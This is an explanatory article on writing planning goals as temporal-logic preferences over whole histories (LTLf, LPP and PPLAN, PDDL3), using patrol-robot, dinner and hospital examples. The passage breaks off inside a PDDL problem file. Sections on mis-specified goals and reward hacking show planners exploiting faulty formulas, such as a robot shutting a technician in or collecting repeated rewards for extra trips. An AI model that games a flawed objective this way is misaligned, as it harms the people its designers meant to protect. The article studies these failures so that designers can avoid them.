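# Writing a planning agent's goals as logical preferences over whole histories, and how such goals go wrong

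## What it means to rank whole histories with formulas

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with choosing a course of action before acting. A planning program, or planner, takes a description of the current world, a list of available actions and a goal, and searches for a sequence of actions that achieves the goal. In classical planning, the goal describes only the end of the plan, such as a parcel being at the depot. A richer kind of goal covers the entire course of the plan. Users write such goals in temporal logic, a formal language for facts that change over time, and can use several formulas together to rank all possible courses of events from best to worst. This ranking may differ from the one the user had in mind, in which case even a planner that works perfectly will follow the wrong ranking.

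### Plans and histories

A planner represents the world by fluents, which are facts that actions can make true or false, such as "the door is open". A state specifies whether each fluent is true or false. An action has preconditions, which must hold before it can happen, and effects, which are the fluents it changes. All other fluents stay the same. A plan is a sequence of actions, and its history is the complete sequence of states and actions from start to end. *Specifying and computing preferred plans* (Bienvenu, Fritz and McIlraith, 2011) calls a history a "situation", and other authors call it a "trajectory" or "trace".

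Consider a patrol robot in a building with three rooms, A, B and C, and a charging dock. C is a server room, so narrow that the robot blocks the way out if somebody is working there. The fluents are at(x), for the robot's position; seen(x), which becomes true when the robot enters x and stays true; and occupied(C). The robot's only action is go(x). Its precondition is that the robot is somewhere other than x, and its effects are that at(x) and seen(x) become true and the robot's old position becomes false. A technician is in C at instants 0 and 1 and has left by instant 2. Here are the positions in two possible histories, instant by instant:

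- h1: dock, A, B, C, dock
- h2: dock, C, B, A, dock

Histories h1 and h2 end in the same state, with the robot at the dock, all three rooms seen, and C empty. But in h1 the robot visited A before B and entered C after the technician had left, while in h2 it visited B before A and shut the technician in. A final-state goal depends only on the last state, so no such goal over these fluents can distinguish h1 from h2.

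A designer could add a fluent that records the past, such as "the robot has been in C with somebody inside", and put that in the final-state goal. *Beyond Classical Planning* (Baier, Fritz and colleagues, 2008) turns this trick into a general method. The paper starts from the fact that users often care how a plan reaches its goal. A traveller, for example, may want to book the flight before the hotel, or to keep at least $100 in the bank throughout. The method translates temporal formulas into finite machines and stores each machine's current state as extra facts in the planning problem, so that planners made for final-state goals can handle the formulas. Somebody still has to decide what the extra facts should record, and does so by writing the formulas.

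*Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2013) recounts that computer scientists first proposed linear temporal logic (LTL) for specifying concurrent programs. Fahiem Bacchus and Froduald Kabanza brought it into planning in the mid-1990s. They proposed that a goal pick out desirable sequences of states, and that a plan be correct if carrying it out yields one of those sequences. Such goals became known as temporally extended goals, and the old final-state goal is a special case. Bacchus and Kabanza also used temporal formulas to cut down the planner's search, and their planner TLPlan won the 2002 International Planning Competition. The approach is still in use. *Incremental LTLf Synthesis* (De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that receives a new goal while pursuing an old one. The agent must satisfy the old goal over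 the whole history from the beginning, and the new goal only from the moment it arrives.

### Four operators

LTLf is the reading of LTL over finite histories (some formulas mean something quite different over infinite ones). Number the instants of a history from 0 to n. A formula is true or false at each instant, and it is true of the history if it is true at instant 0. Write φ and ψ for any two formulas. Then, at instant i:

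- next φ is true if i is not the last instant and φ is true at i + 1;
- eventually φ is true if φ is true at some instant from i to n;
- always φ is true if φ is true at every instant from i to n;
- φ until ψ is true if ψ is true at some instant j, with i ≤ j ≤ n, and φ is true at every instant from i up to but not including j.

De Giacomo and Vardi treat only "next" and "until" as basic temporal operators. "Eventually φ" is short for "true until φ", and "always φ" is short for "not eventually not φ". The two patrol histories include a true and a false example for each operator.

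| Formula | In words | h1 | h2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| next at(A) | the robot's first move is to A | true | false |
| eventually (at(C) and not occupied(C)) | at some point the robot is in C while C is empty | true | false |
| always not (at(C) and occupied(C)) | the robot is never in C while C is occupied | true | false |
| not at(B) until at(A) | the robot reaches A, and stays out of B until then | true | false |

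Small details of these definitions are easy to misread. The formula "not at(B) until at(A)" is false if the robot never leaves the dock, because "until" requires its second part to become true at some point. A fluent with no operator in front of it refers only to the initial state, as Bienvenu and colleagues point out about their own language. A designer who writes "at(dock)" because they want the robot to finish at the dock gets a formula that is true of every history that starts there. Bienvenu and colleagues' language has a separate construct, "final", for the last state.

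The rule "always (if at(C) then next at(dock))" requires the robot to go straight to the dock after each visit to C. If the history ends while the robot is in C, there is no next instant, so "next at(dock)" is false and the robot has broken the rule. De Giacomo, Lespérance and their co-authors therefore also use a weak next, which is automatically true at the last instant. With weak next in place of next, the same history satisfies the rule.

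### Constraints, preferences and rankings

A designer can use a temporal formula as a hard constraint, which every acceptable plan must satisfy, or as a preference, which makes a plan worse if violated but doesn't rule it out. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) distinguishes the corresponding computing problems: finding any behaviour that satisfies the formula, finding the most efficient behaviour that satisfies it, and, if nothing satisfies it fully, finding the behaviour that comes closest.

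The same formula can lead to different behavior depending on whether it is a hard constraint or a preference. Suppose the robot has orders to inspect C, and the technician works there all day. If "never in C while C is occupied" is a hard constraint, no plan is acceptable and the planner reports failure, but if it is a preference, the robot goes in.

A single preference divides histories into those that satisfy it and those that violate it. With several preferences, the designer needs a ranking. Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu (2024), in *Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments*, use a preorder, the standard mathematical object for this. A preorder is a relation, "at least as good as", with two properties: every outcome is at least as good as itself, and if x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. If x and y are each at least as good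 as the other, the user is indifferent between them. If the relation holds in only one direction, one outcome is strictly better. If it holds in neither direction, the outcomes are incomparable. A complete ranking has no incomparable pairs, while a partial ranking may have some.

Their running example is a robot bee with a limited battery that pollinates a garden for a man named Bob. Bob's tulips have the shortest lives, so he most prefers histories in which the bee pollinates tulips first and then some other flower. He least prefers those in which it pollinates only daisies, only orchids or nothing. Two outcomes fall in between. In one, the bee pollinates only tulips, and in the other, it pollinates at least two kinds of flower but starts with daisies or orchids. Bob does not rank these two against each other, which differs from being indifferent between them. If he were indifferent, anything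 better than one would also be better than the other, but when two outcomes are incomparable, that need not be true. Rahmani and colleagues argue that real preferences have such gaps because people must decide with limited information and time, and because some comparisons, such as harm to one person against the lives of several, lack a common measure.

Each of Bob's four outcomes is an LTLf formula. His favourite, for instance, is "(no daisies and no orchids) until (tulips and next eventually (daisies or orchids))". Ranking the formulas ranks the histories. *Sequential Decision Making in Stochastic Games with Incomplete Preferences over Temporal Objectives* (2025) states generally that every preference relation on a set of LTLf formulas induces a preorder on finite histories. If the ranking is partial, there may be no single best history, and the planner has to look for one that no other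 history beats. Finer languages attach grades to formulas, or make them apply only under a stated condition. When chance is involved, a plan leads to a probability distribution over histories, so the planner has to compare distributions.

### When the written ranking is the wrong one

The written ranking is the order over histories that the formulas define, and the intended ranking is the order the designer would endorse. Let H be the set of histories that the agent can bring about. The goal is mis-specified if the two rankings compare some pair of histories in H differently. This does harm if a history that is best in H under the written ranking is worse than another history in H under the intended one. Measuring the harm requires numbers as well as an order, so let V(h) be the intended value of history h. If the planner picks h*, the loss is the highest value of V in H minus V(h*).

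Suppose the patrol robot can choose between h1, h2 and a shorter history h3, in which it goes from the dock to A, then to B, then home. The designer scores each history by adding 5 points if the robot is never in C while C is occupied, 3 if it visits C at all, and 1 if it goes to C first. The designer writes the last two formulas correctly, but for the first writes "not always (at(C) and occupied(C))" instead of "always not (at(C) and occupied(C))". The mistaken formula is false only if the robot spends the entire history in C with the technician. The robot starts at the dock, so every history gets the 5 points.

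| History | Positions | Intended value | Written score |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | dock, A, B, C, dock | 5 + 3 + 0 = 8 | 5 + 3 + 0 = 8 |
| h2 | dock, C, B, A, dock | 0 + 3 + 1 = 4 | 5 + 3 + 1 = 9 |
| h3 | dock, A, B, dock | 5 + 0 + 0 = 5 | 5 + 0 + 0 = 5 |

The planner picks h2, which has the highest written score but the lowest intended value, worse than skipping C altogether. The loss is 8 − 4 = 4.

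The same slip can also go unnoticed. If the last point rewards visiting A before B instead of going to C first, the written scores for h1, h2 and h3 become 9, 8 and 6, and the intended values become 9, 3 and 6. The two rankings still differ over h2 and h3, but both put h1 on top, so the planner picks h1 and the loss is zero. If the technician locks C on leaving one day, the robot can no longer carry out h1, because it would reach C too late. The planner then picks h2 over h3, for a loss of 3. The formulas are the same as before, and a test on ordinary days would have found nothing wrong with them.

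A similar definition exists for reward functions, which assign a number to each step an agent takes. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022) call a "proxy" reward, the one the agent optimises, unhackable if raising its expected total can never lower the expected total of the true reward. The patrol scores in the table fail this test, since moving from h1 to h2 raises the written score by 1 and lowers the intended value by 4. If the agent may use any policy, including ones that choose actions at random, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of them is constant. For deterministic policies, or a finite set of random ones, non-trivial unhackable pairs always exist. The proof depends on total reward being linear in how often the agent takes each action in each state. A temporal formula has no such form until somebody converts it, so the result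 does not apply directly to written rankings.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines hacking differently. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some base policy, such as ordinary human driving, and optimising the proxy counts as hacking if it earns less true reward than the base policy did. For the patrol robot, switching to h2, worth 4, would count as hacking if its old routine was h3, worth 5, but not if the old routine was worth only 3. In both cases, h2 is worth 4 less than the best available plan. Comparison with that plan is more useful to a designer who wants to know how much true reward is lost through a faulty formula.

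### Where the errors come in

The patrol robot's fault came from what its formula meant, and specialists make the same kind of mistake. Tumova and colleagues give a specification for a surveillance robot that should keep off an epoxy floor. Its last clause, as printed, is "not always epoxy", which any robot satisfies if it is off the epoxy for a single moment. To require the robot to stay off the epoxy altogether, the clause would have to be "always not epoxy". De Giacomo and Vardi define "until" correctly in symbols, but their English explanation swaps its two arguments.

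A set of formulas can also leave something out, which creates the problem of side effects. None of the patrol formulas mentions the fire door between A and B, so two histories that differ only in whether the robot props it open are tied in the written ranking. A planner that breaks ties by speed will prop the door open if that saves a second.

Even if every formula is right and nothing is missing, the rule that combines them may be wrong. Suppose the designer adds six small preferences worth 1 point each, and the robot can satisfy all six only by entering C while the technician is there. If the rule adds up the points, the robot goes in, because 6 is more than the 5 points for staying out. With the same formulas, the robot would stay out under a rule that compares histories on the most important formula first, however many small preferences were added.

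Some agents learn from a reward at each step, so someone has to convert the formulas into step-by-step rewards. "Eventually at(C)" should add its 3 points only once. If the conversion gives 3 points at every instant the robot spends in C, a robot that goes to C, back to the dock, to C again and home gets 6 points, and it can get more by making more trips.

Finally, the vocabulary may lack a fluent the designer needs. Without a sensor for people in C, there is no fluent occupied(C), and the designer cannot write the rule. The logic also has limits. De Giacomo and Vardi show that no LTLf formula is true of exactly the histories of even length, and that LTLf cannot express strict alternation between two conditions from start to finish. They propose a stronger logic, LDLf, that can express both and whose reasoning problems are in the same complexity class. Even in LDLf, a formula about a single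 history can describe only what happened, not what could have happened. If nobody tries to leave C during the patrol, a history in which the exit was clear and one in which it was jammed can look identical. Branching-time logics, whose formulas are about trees of possible histories, can express the difference. In LTLf, the designer has to think beforehand to include a fluent for it, such as "the exit is clear".

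## Choosing dinner: preferences with grades, conditions and time

The patrol robot's designer gave each formula a fixed number of points, and a history earned all of a formula's points or none. But people's preferences often come in degrees. Someone may like take-out best, cooking almost as much and restaurants much less, and may feel differently about cooking when the cupboard is empty. LPP is a language for writing such preferences over whole histories. Bienvenu, Fritz and McIlraith presented a first version in *Planning with Qualitative Temporal Preferences* (2006), along with PPLAN, a planner that looks for the best plan under such preferences. Their 2011 paper gives the full account.

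Both papers use the same example. Claire is tired and hungry, and her goal is to be at home and no longer hungry. She can cook, order take-out or go to a restaurant. To cook, she needs a clean kitchen, a recipe she knows and the ingredients, so she may have to go to the store. Many plans achieve the goal, and Claire likes some of them much better than others.

### Situations and formulas

LPP is built on the situation calculus, a logic in which a situation is a history of actions. The starting situation is S0, and do(a, s) is the situation that results from doing action a in situation s. If Claire orders a pizza and then eats it, the result is do(eat(pizza), do(order(pizza), S0)). Different sequences of actions lead to different situations, so the possible situations form a tree with S0 at its root. The initial state and the effects of actions are known, so a list of actions determines every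 state along the way.

The bottom layer of LPP consists of formulas that are true or false of a history. They use the four temporal operators from the patrol example, plus "final" for conditions on the last state. The formula occ(a) is true if the next action is a, so "Claire eats pizza at some point" becomes "eventually occ(eat(pizza))". With quantifiers, a user can also write "for some meal x, Claire cooks x" without listing every dish.

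### Graded alternatives

In the next layer, the user lists alternatives from best to worst and gives each one a value, where 0 is ideal and 1 is the worst possible. In the 2011 paper, Claire has two such lists:

- Food: spaghetti [0], pizza [0.4], crêpes [0.5].
- Time: ordering take-out [0], cooking without ever leaving home [0.2], ordering in a restaurant [0.7], cooking but leaving home at some point [0.9].

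A history's weight is the value of the first alternative on the list that is true of it. If none is true, the weight is 1, so a dinner of duck gets 1 for food. A dinner of both pizza and crêpes gets 0.4, the same as pizza alone. The gaps between values express how strongly Claire prefers one food to another. She likes pizza and crêpes about equally, and spaghetti much more than either. The values can come from any ordered scale, including a non-numerical one such as best, good, indifferent, bad and worst.

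Bienvenu and colleagues score four plans on an evening when Claire has a clean kitchen and the ingredients for crêpes, but none for spaghetti.

| Plan | Actions | Food | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crêpes | cook crêpes, eat them, clean the dishes | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Groceries | drive to the store, buy ingredients for spaghetti, drive home, cook, eat | 0 | 0.9 |
| Restaurant | drive to the Italian restaurant, order spaghetti, eat, drive home | 0 | 0.7 |
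| Take-out | order a pizza, eat it | 0.4 | 0 |

### "And", "or" and "if"

The third layer combines graded preferences. The weight of "food and time" is the worse of the two weights, and the weight of "food or time" is the better. With "and", the Crêpes plan gets 0.5, Groceries 0.9, Restaurant 0.7 and Take-out 0.4. With "or", Crêpes gets 0.2 and the other three get 0. If every weight is 0 or 1, these rules give the ordinary logical "and" and "or".

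Because "and" takes the worst weight, a plan's combined weight doesn't improve when the plan does better on the preference it already satisfies best. At the Italian restaurant, which serves both spaghetti and pizza, Claire's time weight is 0.7 whichever she orders, and her food weight is 0 for spaghetti and 0.4 for pizza. The weight of "food and time" is 0.7 in both cases, so the planner may order the pizza, although Claire prefers spaghetti and it takes no longer. Even crêpes at the French restaurant would tie with the spaghetti.

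The 2006 version had a remedy called lexand, which ranks plans by "and", then breaks ties by comparing the preferences one at a time in order of importance. With lexand, Claire would get her spaghetti. The 2011 version omits it. Even in 2006, an "and" inside a conditional preference would still have had the problem, because lexand could only combine whole preferences at the top level.

A conditional preference applies only if a condition holds. Claire's example is "if she starts with the ingredients for something she can make, she prefers to cook and to stay at home". She has ingredients for crêpes, so the Crêpes plan gets 0 and the other three get 1. If she had started without such ingredients, every plan would have got 0, even one to eat at the most distant restaurant, because a conditional preference with a false condition counts as perfectly satisfied, just as "if p then q" is true in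 ordinary logic whenever p is false. Claire's condition is about the start of the evening, which no plan can change. If the condition were about something she might do later, a planner could get the perfect weight by making sure she never does it.

### Three ways to rank four dinners

The top layer has three rules for combining several preferences into one ranking: lex, leximin and sum.

Lex ranks plans by the most important preference and uses the next one only to break ties. If the food preference is most important, Restaurant and Groceries tie with a food weight of 0, and the time preference puts Restaurant first. Take-out is third with a food weight of 0.4, and Crêpes is last with 0.5.

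Leximin treats the preferences as equally important. It sorts each plan's weights from best to worst and compares the sorted lists position by position. Take-out becomes (0, 0.4), Restaurant (0, 0.7), Groceries (0, 0.9) and Crêpes (0.2, 0.5). Crêpes is last again because it is the only plan without a weight of 0, the best possible.

Sum adds the weights, which gives Take-out 0.4, Crêpes 0.7, Restaurant 0.7 and Groceries 0.9.

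| Rule | Order, best to worst |
|---|---|
| lex, food first | Restaurant, Groceries, Take-out, Crêpes |
| leximin | Take-out, Restaurant, Groceries, Crêpes |
| sum | Take-out, then Crêpes and Restaurant tied, then Groceries |
| "and" | Take-out, Crêpes, Restaurant, Groceries |

The Crêpes plan ranks last under lex and leximin but ties for second under sum, although Claire's formulas and values are the same in all three cases. It does moderately well on both preferences, and under sum a strength on one preference can make up for a weakness on the other.

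The name "leximin" could mislead a designer who knows it from welfare economics, where it usually refers to a rule that compares the worst-off people first. If LPP's rule compared the worst weights first, the order would be Take-out, Crêpes, Restaurant, Groceries, with Crêpes second instead of last. The designer could therefore write down a ranking quite different from the one they intend.

The rules also require different things from Claire's numbers. Lex needs only the order of the alternatives within each list. Leximin also needs a common scale across lists, so that 0.4 for food is better than 0.7 for time. Sum needs the sizes of the gaps between numbers to be right. Under sum, if Claire had given crêpes 0.45 instead of 0.5, the Crêpes plan would have been alone in second place, and with 0.55 it would have dropped to third. Bienvenu and colleagues chose graded preferences partly because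 people find it hard to put exact numbers on what they want, but anyone who uses sum still has to give exact numbers.

### Two errors in Claire's own preferences

Claire's time preference was worded differently in 2006. Cooking had a weight of 0.2 if she had the ingredients for something she knew how to make, and 0.9 if she did not. Bienvenu and colleagues described the 0.9 case as cooking "when it requires a trip to the grocery store". But "has the ingredients" stood outside any temporal operator, so it referred only to the initial state, like "at(dock)" in the patrol example. On the evening in the table, Claire starts with ingredients for crêpes. If she ignores them and drives to the store for spaghetti, her weight for time under the old formula is 0.2 instead of 0.9. The Groceries plan then has weights (0, 0.2). It moves from last place to first under sum, and also comes first under lex,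 leximin and "and".

The 2011 formula checks whether Claire is always at home, which gives the Groceries plan its 0.9. The new wording has a smaller flaw, because Claire also gets 0.9 if she cooks crêpes, eats them and then drives to the store, even though the trip did not delay her meal.

The 2011 version has a more serious problem. The rules of the dinner domain also permit a fifth plan, in which Claire orders a take-out pizza but doesn't eat it, then drives to the Italian restaurant, orders spaghetti, eats it and drives home. Her time weight is 0 because she has ordered take-out, and her food weight is 0 because she has eaten spaghetti. Bienvenu and colleagues call a plan "ideal" if it fully satisfies every preference, and no plan can beat an ideal one under any of LPP's rules. Claire's formulas therefore rank an unwanted pizza and a trip to a restaurant above all four plans in the table.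 If the planner may use at most five actions, every ideal plan includes a take-out meal that nobody eats.

The fault arises because more than one formula in the list can be true of the same plan, and the first true one decides the weight. Claire presumably thinks of take-out, cooking and restaurants as alternatives, so one repair is to replace "orders take-out" with "orders take-out, never cooks and never orders in a restaurant". The fifth plan then gets 0.7 for time, the same as the Restaurant plan. Ordering the extra pizza no longer raises the score, but it does not lower it either, because none of the formulas is about waste.

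### Searching for the best plan

A planner could generate every possible plan and score each one at the end, but there are usually far too many. PPLAN builds plans forward from the initial state, one action at a time, and keeps track of the preferences as it goes. It does this by progression, which means rewriting each formula after every step into whatever remains to be satisfied. The main rules are:

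- a fluent becomes true or false, depending on the current state;
- next φ becomes φ;
- always φ becomes "φ now, and always φ from the next state on";
- eventually φ becomes "φ now, or eventually φ from the next state on";
- φ until ψ becomes "ψ now, or else φ now and φ until ψ from the next state on".

The planner immediately evaluates the parts of a formula that concern the current state and rewrites the formula to leave only what must still be checked. Take "always at(home)" in the Groceries plan. Claire starts at home, so the formula remains "always at(home)". After she drives to the store, at(home) is false, so the formula becomes false and stays false. The planner can forget earlier states because the rewritten formula contains everything about them that still matters. Bienvenu and colleagues prove that the rewritten formula always gives the same result as evaluating the original on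 the full history. Rewriting can make a formula exponentially longer, so PPLAN simplifies formulas as it goes.

PPLAN calculates two weights for each partial plan to decide which one to extend next. The optimistic weight is the weight the plan would have if everything still undecided turned out well, and the pessimistic weight is the weight it would have if everything still undecided turned out badly. Suppose Claire has cooked and eaten crêpes. Her optimistic food weight is 0, because she might still eat spaghetti, and her pessimistic food weight is 0.5, because nothing can undo the crêpes. As a plan grows, its optimistic weight can only stay the same or get worse, its pessimistic weight can only stay the same or improve, and the real weight always lies between them.

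The 2006 definition can make the optimistic weight of a conditional preference too high. Consider "if Claire ever cooks, she prefers to have stayed at home throughout", and suppose she has just set off for the restaurant. The optimistic assumption is that she will never cook, which makes the condition false and the weight 0. The 2006 definition instead assumed that the condition would come true if it still could. Since Claire has already left home, this gives an optimistic weight of 1, although the Restaurant plan's real weight is 0. A search that uses this weight may put off the best plan and return a worse one. The 2011 definition corrects the mistake by using the condition's pessimistic value to calculate the preference's optimistic weight.

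PPLAN keeps its partial plans in a queue, sorted by optimistic weight, then pessimistic weight, then length. It repeatedly removes the first plan and adds every plan that extends it by one action. If a new plan reaches the goal, PPLAN adds it twice, once as a finished plan with its real weight and once as a partial plan that may still lead to a better one. It stops when the first plan in the queue reaches the goal and its optimistic and pessimistic weights are equal.

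To see why this gives the best plan, suppose PPLAN returns a plan with weight 0.5 when a better plan, with weight 0.4, exists within the length limit. The queue must then contain the better plan or some beginning of it. The optimistic weight of any such beginning is at most 0.4, so either entry would be ahead of the 0.5 plan. PPLAN therefore could not have returned the 0.5 plan first.

The length limit ensures that the search ends. Suppose Claire wants something to be true in the final state that no action can bring about. The optimistic weight treats any wish about the final state as still achievable, so without a limit the planner could extend hopeless plans forever. With the limit, the guarantee covers only plans up to the chosen length. In the dinner example, the planner needs a limit of at least five actions to find the plan with the uneaten pizza.

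### How hard the problem is

Bienvenu and colleagues outline an argument that checking whether a plan is optimal is PSPACE-complete when the planning problem and the preferences use only propositional logic, which has no quantifiers or variables. A problem is in PSPACE if a computer can solve it with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes, and the PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in that class. Propositional planning is already PSPACE-complete without preferences, so adding temporal preferences doesn't move the worst case into a harder class.

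The first step in the argument is to replace the question about weights with questions about plain formulas. Suppose two lists, φ1 [0], φ2 [0.2], φ3 [0.7] and φ4 [0], φ5 [0.5], φ6 [0.9], are joined by "and". A plan that satisfies φ1, φ5 and φ6 has weight 0.5. A better plan would have to satisfy both φ1 and φ4, for a weight of 0, or both φ2 and φ4, for a weight of 0.2. If no plan satisfies either pair, the original plan is optimal.

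The remaining problem is to find out whether any plan satisfies a given formula. With n fluents there can be 2ⁿ states, and a plan may pass through too many of them for the computer to store. For ordinary goals, the computer doesn't need to store the whole plan. To check whether one state can lead to another in 2ⁿ steps, it guesses a state in the middle, checks the first half, and then reuses the same memory to check the second half. It divides each half in the same way until, after n divisions, only single actions are left. It stores only a few states at a time for each level of division.

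This method does not work directly for temporal formulas. A plan may have to return to an earlier state, as when Claire wants to go out and come back before dinner. The shortest plan can therefore have more steps than there are states. Checking the halves separately also loses track of which parts of a formula are already satisfied. Researchers in program verification had solved both problems by adding to each state the formulas that still have to come true, much as progression does. The number of enlarged states is still at most exponential, and the computer can construct them as it needs them, so halving works again. If the plan's length has a polynomial limit, deciding whether a satisfying plan exists becomes NP-complete, because the computer can guess a whole plan and check it quickly.

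### Sixty dinner problems

Bienvenu and colleagues tested PPLAN on 60 versions of the dinner problem, with different initial states, goals and preferences. Most of the best plans had six actions or fewer. The researchers compared PPLAN with two blind searches. Breadth-first search tries all the short plans before any longer ones, while depth-first search follows one line of actions as far as it can before backing up. Both blind searches were given the weight of the best plan in advance, so they could stop as soon as they found a plan with that weight. The researchers counted the nodes each method expanded, meaning the partial plans it extended.

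They report that PPLAN expanded fewer nodes than both blind searches in 55 of the 60 problems, often by a factor of ten or more. Their table shows only 52 clear wins, and in several of those, one or both of the blind searches ran out of memory. In the other three problems, PPLAN tied with breadth-first search, and in one of them depth-first search expanded slightly fewer nodes than either, 389 against 408.

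Both blind searches beat PPLAN on four problems, and only breadth-first search beat it on a fifth. Bienvenu and colleagues attribute the four results to how they set up the comparison. In each of the four, the best plan was short but did not fully satisfy Claire's preferences. PPLAN found it quickly but had to keep searching to confirm that no plan was better, while the blind searches could stop as soon as they found it. The researchers also point out that PPLAN compares plans by weight before length, so it can pursue a long plan that still looks perfect before a short one that is slightly worse but turns out to be the best.

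PPLAN expanded more than 10,000 nodes in two problems. It expanded 51,753 in one, where both blind searches ran out of memory, and 16,878 in the other, where breadth-first search expanded only 432. Bienvenu and colleagues then added two hard constraints: no two drives in a row, and no cooking or ordering without eating immediately afterwards. These reduced PPLAN's node counts to 8,157 and 340. In another problem, however, the constraints raised the count from 257 to 19,137 and changed the plan from seven actions to six. They also would not fully solve the problem of the uneaten pizza, since Claire could still get two perfect weights by eating the pizza and then going out for spaghetti.

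The best plan PPLAN finds is not always the shortest. In one problem, it returned a plan with five actions, although breadth-first search found one with two actions and the same weight. Claire's written preferences did not mention length, so the three unnecessary actions did not affect the plan's ranking.

PPLAN was a test program, and Bienvenu and colleagues say it could not compete with the planners built for competitions. Its main weakness is that the optimistic weight ignores progress. If Claire wants to clean the kitchen and eat pizza at some point, a partial plan that includes one of these scores no better than a plan that includes neither, because both wishes can still come true. Baier and McIlraith later added estimates of how many more actions it would take to fulfil a wish, and in some cases their planner expanded about a tenth as many nodes.

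### Earlier languages

LPP developed from PP, the language in *Planning with Preferences using Logic Programming* (Son and Pontelli, 2004). PP has three layers: basic desires, which are temporal formulas; atomic preferences, which rank desires; and general preferences, which combine these rankings. LPP keeps these layers and adds the rules lex, leximin and sum on top of them, along with quantifiers, conditional preferences and the graded values. In PP, Claire can rank spaghetti above pizza and pizza above crêpes, but she cannot express that the first gap is large and the second small.

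The two languages also treat lists and "and" differently. In PP, if two plans both include spaghetti, the comparison moves on to pizza and then to crêpes, so a plan in which Claire eats all three beats a plan with spaghetti alone. In LPP, those two plans tie. PP's "and" ranks one plan above another only if the first is strictly better on every preference. Among Claire's four dinners, that ranks only one of the six pairs, Take-out over Crêpes. PP's "or" requires a plan to be at least as good on every preference and strictly better on one, which adds only Restaurant over Groceries. Bienvenu and colleagues object that this is an odd meaning for "or", since a plan that fully satisfies one of two preferences should satisfy "one or the other".

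In *A General Framework for Expressing Preferences in Causal Reasoning and Planning*, Schaub, Delgrande and Tompits instead use formulas that compare two histories, labelled l for lower and h for higher. If the formula is true of the pair, h is at least as good as l. This makes comparisons easy to write. "Claire eats earlier in h than in l" is a single formula, whereas an LPP user would have to list a separate grade for each possible dinner time. The formulas can also add up quantities over a history, such as the total cost of its actions, and the paper shows how to translate PP into this language.

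A conditional preference in this framework has the form "the condition and α hold in l, and the condition and β hold in h". If the condition is false in either history, the preference does not rank the pair, so a history cannot rank higher just because the condition is false in it. However, Schaub and colleagues' preferences about order have a similar problem. In one of their examples, the user wants one event to happen before another. A history in which the first event never happens does not violate the preference, so it ranks as high as one in which both happen in the right order.

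Because a formula can compare histories in any way, it might rank one history above a second and the second above a third, yet leave the first and third unranked. Schaub and colleagues add the missing comparisons, which can produce cycles in which each history is at least as good as the next. They leave weights on preferences to future work. Bienvenu and colleagues therefore claim that LPP has two advantages over this framework. Users can express how strongly they prefer something, and any two plans can be compared. In some languages that allow unranked pairs, deciding whether one outcome is better than another is NP-complete.

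Complete rankings are convenient for a planner, but they require the user to compare every pair of outcomes. The owner of the robot bee, who did not rank two of his four outcomes against each other, could not express that in LPP. He would have to declare one better or call them equally good. Bienvenu and colleagues consider this a reasonable tradeoff. They report that people who used or reviewed the language found its combination rules useful, but had not tested this in a usability study. They also show that LPP can reproduce a simpler method, in which each goal has a penalty and a plan's score is the total penalty for the goals it misses. The user gives each goal the value 0 and its negation the value of the penalty, then combines them all with sum.

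## Adding up penalties: the planning competition language PDDL3

PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, is the standard language for describing planning problems. Research groups use it in the International Planning Competition, where they test their planners on the same problems. For the fifth competition, in 2006, Alfonso Gerevini and Derek Long designed PDDL3, a version with temporal formulas, preferences and a penalty for each violated preference. It ranks histories by their total penalty, much as LPP's sum rule does. Gerevini and Long (2005) argue in *Plan Constraints and Preferences in PDDL3* that earlier versions gave users too few ways to express what makes a plan good. If a problem contained no numerical quantities such as fuel, the only measure of a plan's quality was its size.

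### The operators

PDDL3 has a fixed list of temporal operators. In the table, φ and ψ are conditions on a single state, and t is a time.

| Operator | True of a history if |
|---|---|
| at end φ | φ is true in the last state |
| always φ | φ is true in every state |
| sometime φ | φ is true in at least one state |
| at-most-once φ | φ is never true, or is true during a single unbroken stretch of states |
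| sometime-before φ ψ | whenever φ is true, ψ was true in a strictly earlier state |
| sometime-after φ ψ | whenever φ is true, ψ is true in the same state or a later one |
| within t φ | φ is true in some state no later than time t |
| always-within t φ ψ | whenever φ is true, ψ is true in the same state or a later one, at most t time units on |
| hold-during t1 t2 φ | φ is true from t1 up to but not including t2 |
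| hold-after t φ | φ is true after time t |

In PDDL3, a condition with no operator in front of it refers to the last state, whereas in LPP and LTLf it refers to the first. The designer who wrote "at(dock)" to make the patrol robot finish at the dock would therefore get the right result in PDDL3.

Other operators are easier to get wrong. "Sometime-before at(B) at(A)" requires the robot to visit A before B, even though the formula names B first. The formula is also true if the robot visits neither room, unlike "not at(B) until at(A)", which requires a visit to A. If the robot starts in B, no plan can satisfy the formula, because no state comes before the initial one. "At-most-once" counts stretches of time, so an hour's wait in C counts as one visit. A patrol that starts and ends at the dock violates "at-most-once at(dock)", because the start counts as the first visit.

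Gerevini and Long's report gives an inconsistent account of "hold-after". They describe it as requiring φ to be true after time t, but translate it into "sometime-after d φ", where d is a dummy fact that becomes true at time t and stays true. If the plan runs past t, a history satisfies this translation whenever φ is true in its last state, even if φ was false for most of the time after t. To require φ throughout, the translation would have to be "always (if d then φ)", the form they use for "hold-during".

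PDDL3 leaves out "until" and "next", does not allow one temporal operator inside another, and cannot express that an action occurs. Gerevini and Long rejected "next" because several actions can run in parallel, so an unrelated action may produce the next state. PDDL3 can still express the patrol rule "always (if at(C) then next at(dock))" in another form if the robot does one thing at a time. In plans whose actions have no durations, the number in "always-within" counts steps, so "always-within 1 at(C) at(dock)" also forces the robot to go straight from C to the dock.

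### A problem file and two plans

In the following invented problem, a hospital robot carries parcels from a store to the pharmacy. The short route goes through a ward where patients are asleep, and the long route makes every parcel late. The designer wants the robot to keep out of the ward and to deliver each parcel within 30 minutes. A separate domain file describes the actions.

```
(define (problem evening-round)
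  (:domain hospital)
  (:objects p1 p2 p3 p4 p5 p6 p7 p8 - parcel)
  (:init (robot-at store))
  (:goal (forall (?p - parcel) (delivered ?p)))
  (:constraints (and
    (preference quiet-ward
      (always (not (robot-at ward))))
    (forall (?p - parcel)
      (preference on-time (within 30 (delivered ?p))))))
  (:metric minimize
    (+ (* 10 (is-violated quiet-ward))
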